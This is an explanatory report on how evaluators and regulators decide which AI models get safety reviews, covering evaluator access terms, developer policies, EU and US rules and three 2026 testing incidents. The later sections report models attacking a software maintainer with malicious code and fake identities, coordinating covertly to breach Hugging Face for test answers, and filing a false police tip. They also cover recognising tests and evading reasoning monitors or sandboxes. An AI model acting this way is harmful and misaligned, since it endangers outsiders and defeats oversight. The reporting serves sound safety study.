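AISI has also found that tests with a fixed budget systematically underestimate what advanced models can do, especially newer ones. Some now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. An evaluator who can skip half its runs might therefore do better to give the others a larger budget than to finish early. Either way, the logic resembles Keen's, because effort goes where it does the most good. But optstop applies that logic within a test the evaluator has already decided to run, so it does not help evaluators choose which model to test. It also saves computing time rather than the hours of biologists and red-teamers, which are usually scarcer.

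A precise result can still be wrong if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how Anthropic measures this. An automated investigator examines the model's internal activity during an audit conversation, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested seems to have influenced what the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

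cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The objection is fair, and it applies with more force to outside tests. More runs reduce random error but not this kind, and an evaluator with only API access cannot look at the internal activity. It can read the model's reasoning if the developer allows it, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. Here deeper access would help more than additional time.

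### Consent in place of rank

Larrey wanted to stop rank from determining who was treated first. In AI testing, the developer's consent can similarly determine which systems get examined, regardless of need. The parallel is imperfect because an officer wanted the surgeon to see him first, while a developer may not want a review at all. It can use its influence to be reviewed first, for the credibility or the help in finding flaws, or to avoid a review that could delay a release.

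So far, it is hard to show that relying on developers' consent has led evaluators to review the wrong models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in evaluators for long stays, and both make models that a severity-first rule would place near the top anyway. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. But if the maker of an equally dangerous model refused, evaluators could do nothing before the release except ask again.

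Refusals could also make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose four of ten new models have a serious flaw, and the developers of two of those four refuse outside testing while all the others agree. Even evaluators who miss nothing would find serious flaws in only two of the eight models they test, or 25%, when the true figure is 40%. They would also have little reason to suspect the two untested models, even though those most need examining.

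Long stays create another problem. Larrey had to leave the wounded at Naumburg to follow the Guard, which was unhurt, and a team of evaluators inside one company may similarly have little to do in a week when two competitors release new models. This drawback may well be worth accepting, because people who already know a company's systems can notice things that a visitor would miss. But an agreement could let the team leave for two weeks when another developer needs it more.

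Consent also affects what evaluators may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. On 15 October Anthropic announced much deeper access for six METR staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, and EconoTimes that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Both terms applied in the next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators freely stated their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

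The terms that METR accepted from Anthropic varied a great deal over ten weeks:

| Published | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's say over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | API access for 10 business days, company information | Could review and edit |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | API access for 10 business days | Could review and edit |
| 20 October | Risk report of August | The internal report alone | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
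| 5 November | Speed-up of research by AI | Much more internal information | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | API access, company information | Could review and edit |

METR agreed to the final wording of all three model summaries, but the evaluators with the most access could still show their readers the least. This is perhaps unavoidable, since a review of one document contains little to redact. Deeper access therefore changes what the public has to take on trust. Readers of the November assessment don't have to rely on Anthropic's judgement alone, but they do have to rely on METR's. METR makes this easier by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, a right that its agreement protects.

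Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help people misuse the models, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information could serve safety by slowing a race between developers, but it also protects the company's business, and an outsider cannot tell which consideration decided a particular redaction.

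These reasons justify secrecy about some findings better than they justify limits on testing. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can spend three weeks with a model as discreetly as three days. A simpler explanation for short access and shared connections is that developers are in a hurry to release, and that computing power used by testers could serve customers instead. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that these limits seem to result from the system being voluntary.

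Developers have come under some pressure to consent. Anthropic and other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These companies must therefore have an evaluator, but they can still choose which one to invite and which model to show it. A government can sometimes get more by asking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company released its new models in June to a small group of trusted partners first, at the US government's request. METR or Apollo could make the same request, but they have far less influence if the company refuses.

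Evaluators could at least make developers' refusals visible by publishing a list of the models they had asked to test, ranked by the evaluators' own rule, with the access each developer granted. Readers could then see when a model that ranked high on need had received no outside review. Developers might resent the list, which would be a risk for evaluators who depend on their goodwill, so several evaluators would have good reason to publish it together.

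## How developers and laws decide which models get a full review

Developers decide which of their models to test thoroughly and which to check only lightly long before an outside evaluator asks for access. Most large developers do this under a published safety policy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers had published a policy by the time of its survey. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since adopted or proposed their own rules for sorting models. These rules meet two of the three conditions for triage, though hardly anyone calls them that: somebody assesses each model, and an agreed rule determines what happens next.

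The policies seldom mention the third condition, scarcity, but it has already changed one of them. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a round of tests every three months. The company found this schedule too tight, even though it tested only its own models and had complete access to them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one round finished three days late and that the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

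### What sets off a full evaluation

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reserve the most scrutiny for models that may be more dangerous than any they have assessed before, but they identify these models differently.

Google decides mainly by whether the model is new. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it makes a full assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model, although it may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The assessment estimates how close the model is to a "critical capability level", at which, without safeguards, it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google has set these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also uses lower alert thresholds to flag when a later version might reach the critical level before the next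 full assessment.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the critical level is a score of 80, each new version gains 6 points, and Google fully assesses every third version. A model could gain 18 points between assessments, so the alert should go off 18 points below the critical level, at 62. If progress doubles to 12 points a version, Google has to lower the alert to 44 or assess every version, in which case 68 is low enough. The framework allows both responses. When progress speeds up, the developer must either do more full assessments or accept more false alarms.

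Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and explains whether Anthropic believes their benefits justify their risks. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting, and automated research.

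From October 2024, Anthropic made a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computing power, adjusted for better methods) or after six months of improvements made after the main training. The company has since dropped these numbers and now decides what counts as a significant change.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been in its second version since April 2025, and in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of the framework's thresholds, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. This trigger is somewhat broader than the other two because it depends on existing safeguards as well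 as the model's capabilities.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. Less understood threats go into a separate research category while the company develops ways to test for them. Requiring a risk to be measurable is reasonable, because nobody can sort models by something they cannot measure, but it means that a danger without a good test has no threshold to trigger a review.

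OpenAI applied one of its thresholds in August. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. The system card for GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days later.

OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the capability, without waiting for proof that the model had it. This approach suits tests that can show a model has an ability but can never show that it lacks one. The early warning also left nearly four weeks for further work, about twice the ten working days METR had with some of Anthropic's models.

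### Updates and lesser models

Most releases are not new flagships, so these policies save the most work when developers update a model. Google first runs a short check on a later version of a model it has already assessed. The check covers the version's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks, and may include light versions of Google's danger tests. Google repeats the full assessment only if the version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model safe enough. Google may also use the short check on models behind the frontier.

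A rule like this needs a fixed point of comparison. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed. Suppose Google treats a 10% rise in a model's score as material, and each update raises the score by 4%. The third update after a full assessment qualifies, because 1.04 × 1.04 × 1.04 is about 1.12. If Google compared each version with the one before, no update would ever qualify.

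Anthropic's policy has the same protection, because it compares each new model with one whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. If the new model is not significantly more capable, it gets a system card, and Anthropic will probably discuss it together with similar models in the next Risk Report. OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can run on many models and adds slower expert work when the results show a need for it. Like the AI Security Institute's tiers, these arrangements all depend on a light test to show when a deeper one is necessary.

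The light tests mostly measure capability, so they can miss a model whose safeguards have weakened. OpenAI's autumn models, for example, became easier to jailbreak, which can happen without a rise in benchmark scores. Developers do test safeguards separately, but it would be safer if a marked drop in refusals of dangerous requests also triggered a full review.

### Models that never leave the company

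A model can do harm before its release if its developer relies on it for research. Anthropic's policy describes how such a model could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that people use to judge their safety. All three developers' policies therefore cover some internal use, but none treats it quite like a public release.

Anthropic must analyse an internal model if it could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those of the models already covered. This includes at least any model the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The analysis is due within 30 days after the company determines that the model qualifies, so the model may be in use for a month before anyone outside the company reads about it, or longer if the company is late in making that determination.

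Google requires approval for "high-risk internal deployments" of models that cross its thresholds for AI research or for stealth, the ability to evade basic oversight. It does not require its misuse safeguards for internal deployment, because it holds that background checks and access restrictions deal with dishonest staff. OpenAI's framework also covers important agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's second version, welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate.

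The developers have good reason to test internal models differently for misuse, since a few thousand vetted employees are less likely than millions of strangers to ask for help making a nerve agent. This reason does not apply to sabotage, where the danger comes from the model itself, which may have more valuable things to tamper with inside the company than outside.

### Who applies the rule

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

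Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also ask for an outside review. This resembles a rule for sending the most serious cases to a specialist, but the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

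OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable analysis, calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The section is a single paragraph, so the criticism seems fair.

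So at all three companies, the people who sort the models work for the organisation that wants to release them. That doesn't mean the companies sort badly. OpenAI published its finding about Astra, which it could have kept to itself. But outsiders can't easily check a developer's decision that a model doesn't need a full review, because there is usually little to read about it.

### Europe's threshold and its exception for similar models

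The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

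Developers can estimate the number before training begins. A common approximation is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it gives 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above. Only the second model falls under the presumption, though users would probably have trouble telling the two apart.

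The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, and one of the criteria is how many businesses use the model. The law chiefly concerns models on the European market, so it largely doesn't apply to a model that stays inside a company.

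The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has completed the full process and been found to have acceptable risks. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on light benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm, and know of no change in its design or safeguards that would increase the risk. If the model meets these conditions for a given risk, the developer does not need outside evaluators for that risk.

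This provision is more sophisticated than a rule based on capability alone. If a model closely resembles one that reviewers have examined thoroughly, a full review is less likely to find anything new, and the reviewers can do more good by examining other models. Because the Code also compares safeguards, it covers an update that makes a model refuse fewer requests. The drawback is that if the full review of the reference model missed a flaw, every similar model can inherit both the flaw and the favorable result.

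The Code also lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to find qualified ones, as long as it allows for the added uncertainty. This is realistic, since the law cannot create experts. But it means that models released in a wave, when evaluators are busiest, are the most likely to miss outside review, however dangerous they are. A triage rule would instead reassign an evaluator from a less urgent case.

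The Act's duties for developers of new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The releases of October and November 2026 were therefore among the first from companies that the Commission could fine. OpenAI has responded to the Code and to a California law on frontier AI with a separate governance framework that draws on its existing one.

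### Three proposals in the US Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, none of which has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. *Congress moves at tech pace* sets out the tiers in the July 2026 version. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations counts as a frontier developer. It counts as a large one if it also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A third tier covers very large developers. The 10²⁶ threshold is ten times Europe's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European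 presumption but not the American bill.

Much of the outside scrutiny in that version applied to companies instead of individual models. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that every frontier developer would publish a report before or when it deployed a new or substantially modified model, but an independent audit would check once a year whether a large developer followed its chosen safety framework. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, only very large developers would have an independent verifier judge whether their safety practices were good enough. At the autumn's pace of about one release a week, some fifty models could come out between two audits. Trahan has since revised the bill, which still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

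Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers of advanced models to get approval before each release. Independent verifiers would also do the testing under this system. Hashim and colleagues consider the system a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment, so the draft covers models that the public never uses. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. An emergency power would start almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline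 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

If approval were compulsory, developers could not release a model until it had been reviewed, so a delay would cost the developer money instead of exposing the public to an unexamined model. However, developers would press the regulator to hurry, and it would need to be able to defend the order of its reviews.

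It would also need reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier federal proposal for depending on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to develop. The institute was worried partly because federal law would displace state laws before anything could replace them. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so that concern no longer applies, but there is still a shortage of assessors. The shortage may soon get worse. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so they will all be looking for auditors in the same month.

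### Fixed thresholds and judgement

With a fixed threshold, everybody knows in advance which models will need a review, which is especially useful during a release wave. A company planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations can book evaluators months before the model exists. If a review is required only when a model is "significantly more capable", nobody can be sure it needs one until the first test results are in, and by then the evaluators may have promised their time to someone else.

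Thresholds are also hard to dispute. A product team that is late for a launch can argue that its model is only slightly better than the last one, and its colleagues may want to believe it, but the team can't argue that way about a count of operations. Larrey's indifference to rank was useful for a similar reason, because an officer couldn't use his rank to negotiate being treated first.

But compute thresholds go out of date. If the computing power used to train the largest models grew fourfold each year, a threshold that only the largest model reached at first would be 1/64 of the largest model's total three years later. Dozens of unremarkable models might then exceed it. This overtriage would do most harm when reviewers were already overloaded. The European Commission can amend its threshold to keep up with this growth, although each change makes the rule a little less predictable.

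A computing threshold can also miss dangerous models. Better supporting software can make a model far more capable without further training, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. A developer can also stop a training run just below the threshold. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, US bills often set a high training threshold, which spares small companies a lot of paperwork but makes such misses more likely.

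Thresholds based on capability avoid some of these problems, since they concern what a model can do, but it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, with AI as a plausible cause. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so a doubled rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Anyone applying this threshold has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

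Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since its February rewrite of the policy. In July it decided that AI would not meet the threshold by greatly speeding up research if other sources of progress slowed down and the overall rate stayed the same. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out an earlier version of the threshold with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

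The consequences of crossing a threshold also matter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In this year's rewrite of the policy, the company dropped that unconditional commitment, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. A threshold that can halt a company gives its staff a strong motive to conclude that no model has crossed it, much stronger than if crossing it only triggered a review.

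In February, Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, and its response suggests a reasonable compromise. It had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This simple rule determined which models got a report, and the company used its judgement to weigh the evidence.

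A fixed threshold should probably determine which models must be reviewed, and evaluators should be free to add models that fall below it. Exempting a model above the threshold should be harder than adding one below it. The European system works roughly this way, since the developer has to argue for an exception and the Commission decides. This approach will produce some unnecessary reviews, which seems acceptable when few models are waiting. When many are waiting, evaluators still have to decide which to examine first, because the threshold doesn't rank the models above it.

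### What the triggers measure

Ranking models by expected benefit would require knowing at least four things: how much harm a model could do, how likely it is to have a flaw, how soon the harm could follow, and whether a review would change the outcome. The table compares the main triggers on these four points. "By proxy" means the trigger uses something easier to measure, such as computing power or novelty.

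| Trigger for fuller review | Possible severity | Likelihood of a flaw | Urgency | Chance that review changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model significantly more capable than those already analysed (Anthropic) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Internal model doing large-scale autonomous research (Anthropic) | Yes | No | No | No |
| First external release of a new frontier model (Google) | By proxy | No | Partly | No |
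| Later version with a material gain in capability (Google) | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover (OpenAI) | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Training above 10²⁵ operations (EU AI Act) | By proxy | No | No | No |
| No close match with a model already judged safe (EU Code of Practice) | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Training above 10²⁶ operations, with further duties by company size (FRONTIER Act, July version) | By proxy | No | No | No |
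| Planned release of an advanced model (MONITOR Act) | By proxy | No | Partly | No |
| Planned internal or external deployment (SAFE AI Act draft) | By proxy | No | Partly | No |

Most of these are versions of Larrey's severity-first rule, usually applied through a proxy for severity. Urgency matters only in that a review must happen before release, which doesn't help evaluators choose between two models due out on the same day. The emergency powers in the American proposals respond to urgency, but they are meant for stopping a model, not for deciding which one to examine.

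No trigger depends on whether the review would change anything. At other stages, Anthropic considers this when it decides whether to run uplift trials, and Google considers whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public when it decides whether a release is acceptable. Neither company moves a model up the queue because there is still time to fix it. A rule could do so based on how many weeks remain before release and whether the developer has agreed to delay if reviewers find something serious, both of which the developer already knows.

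The omission matters most while review is voluntary, because some developers will act on a finding and others may not. If Congress let a regulator block any covered model, the regulator could stop a release over a serious finding even if the developer didn't cooperate. It could then rank models mainly by severity, with less risk of using its limited hours on a model whose developer would ignore the result.

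## Three testing incidents of July 2026 and what they show about sorting AI systems

Most of these rules treat release as the dangerous moment and review as a precaution against it. But in three incidents in July 2026, AI models acted against outsiders during testing. Each incident raises a different problem for deciding which systems to examine first.

### A test that reached real people

To compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on them a total of 122 times in late July. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other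 two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that several cases only narrowly avoided harm and that this depended on people being vigilant.

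The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what a capable attacker could do, so Mythos 5 did not have to break out of anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The institute also had not told the models to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary before.

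A system under review can harm people outside the review, whereas a wounded soldier normally can't unless he has a disease like the typhus that spread through the hospitals at Brünn. Estimates of a review's benefit should therefore subtract the expected harm from the review itself. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of leading to a fix that prevents $5 million of harm, so its expected benefit is $500,000. If it also has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million breach, its net value falls to $300,000. Halving the risk of a breach would add $100,000 and may be a better use of money than hiring another tester.

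Most tests carry no such risk. A model that answers virology questions without any tools can't affect anyone outside the test. The danger comes mainly from tests that let a model act with internet access and without its usual safeguards, and evaluators mainly need such tests for the most capable models. Under a severity-first rule, evaluators therefore start with the models that are most dangerous to test.

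One remedy is to simulate everything. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing Astra did could affect a real person. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. Simulation makes the test less realistic, however, because a capable model may recognise it.

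The incident also used up scarce review time. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. Anthropic and OpenAI had released three models between them in September.

### A model with no release date

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the second incident mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI was testing, with reduced safeguards, on a very hard set of hacking exercises. The set had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many copies of the model were working separately, and some of them found unauthorised ways to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Of the exercises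 they discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one copy leaves a message for others |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The models' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | The models re-establish their message board and regain internet access |
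| 10–12 July | The models use exposed credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Evaluators who reviewed models in order of release date would never have reached this one, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Like the wounded Russians at Vitebsk, it was on no one's list. A severity-first ranking that included internal models would probably have put it near the top, since in its first disclosure OpenAI (2026) described the model as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

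It is less clear that an earlier review would have prevented the breach. OpenAI had a warning about six weeks beforehand, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. A reviewer in June might well have found the same thing and reported it to people who did nothing. The weakest step was getting somebody to act on the findings. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a run.

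OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident and the next incident may look different.

Both incidents happened because a model kept looking for a way to complete a task that was impossible, or that it had reason to think was impossible. Evaluators want very hard tasks because easy ones no longer distinguish between strong models, so making tests more informative may also make them more dangerous. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

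Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports similar incidents at Anthropic, where Mythos 5 and an internal research model were among the models that gained unauthorised access to real systems before deployment. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it undertriaged its records, because the search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January and came to light only in August.

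Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that came next. A quick scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A light first test followed by a closer look can work well if the first test looks for something simple and hard to miss, such as a web address.

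### A small model and a police form

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips, and the model used the form to submit an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited purchases and anything destructive, among other things, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

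The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

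A ranking by capability would have placed Haiku 4.5 last or close to it, and one false tip is a weak reason to reverse that ranking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and the conduct as much less severe than its models' cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic is judging its own product, though the tip's landing in a spam folder supports its assessment. A tester with a free week in July would still have done more good by examining Mythos 5.

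A review of Haiku 4.5 might also have missed the problem, which came from giving the model a vague task and access to live websites. The model would have been harmless if Anthropic had asked it to summarise a document. It would therefore make more sense to rank a model together with what it is allowed to do, as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization does for a software flaw and the organisation that has it.

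How much a model is used also matters. Suppose a leading model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks and performs a million tasks a month, while a cheap model does so once in 100,000 tasks and performs 50 million. The leading model will cause 100 incidents a month and the cheap one 500. The cheap model should be reviewed first unless its incidents are, on average, less than a fifth as serious. A false tip that lands in a spam folder is presumably that minor, but one that sends detectives to an innocent person's door may not be.

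### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a quick look reveals roughly how a model behaves. But a model may behave differently when it is being watched, unlike the wounds that Larrey's jury examined in 1813, which looked the same whether or not a surgeon was present. Even small models may do this. In its 2025 system card for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

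Newer models make the problem worse. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds a similar trend in the institute's own pre-release tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected.

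*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't detect reasoning the model doesn't write down. The article also describes an experiment in which the institute told models to try to get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

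Those figures leave out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The institute had also told it to escape, so the experiment measured ability, not inclination. But the article adds that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, which is a concern for anyone sorting models by a quick test.

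The institute's follow-up to its July incident shows that a quick look can mislead. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the record of the original attack up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In one version they let the model continue in a simulation, and in the other they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

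After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every observed run with as many as 16 edits. Even when explicitly instructed not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

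Asking a model what it would do is about the easiest test to run, but it sorts models by their answers, and here that would have put the most aggressive model in the same group as the best-behaved one.

The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack. Anthropic's training may have improved, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement came from the model's awareness that it might be under evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Full simulation protects outsiders, but it is therefore least informative about one of the models that most need testing.

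Believing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. In the original incident, Mythos 5 justified its attack by wrongly stating that its targets were part of the exercise. A model might therefore behave well because it thinks somebody is grading it, or badly because it thinks nobody real is involved. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing such misconduct as play-acting, since a model can make the same mistake when its targets are real, and some models state that they are in a simulation even in ordinary use.

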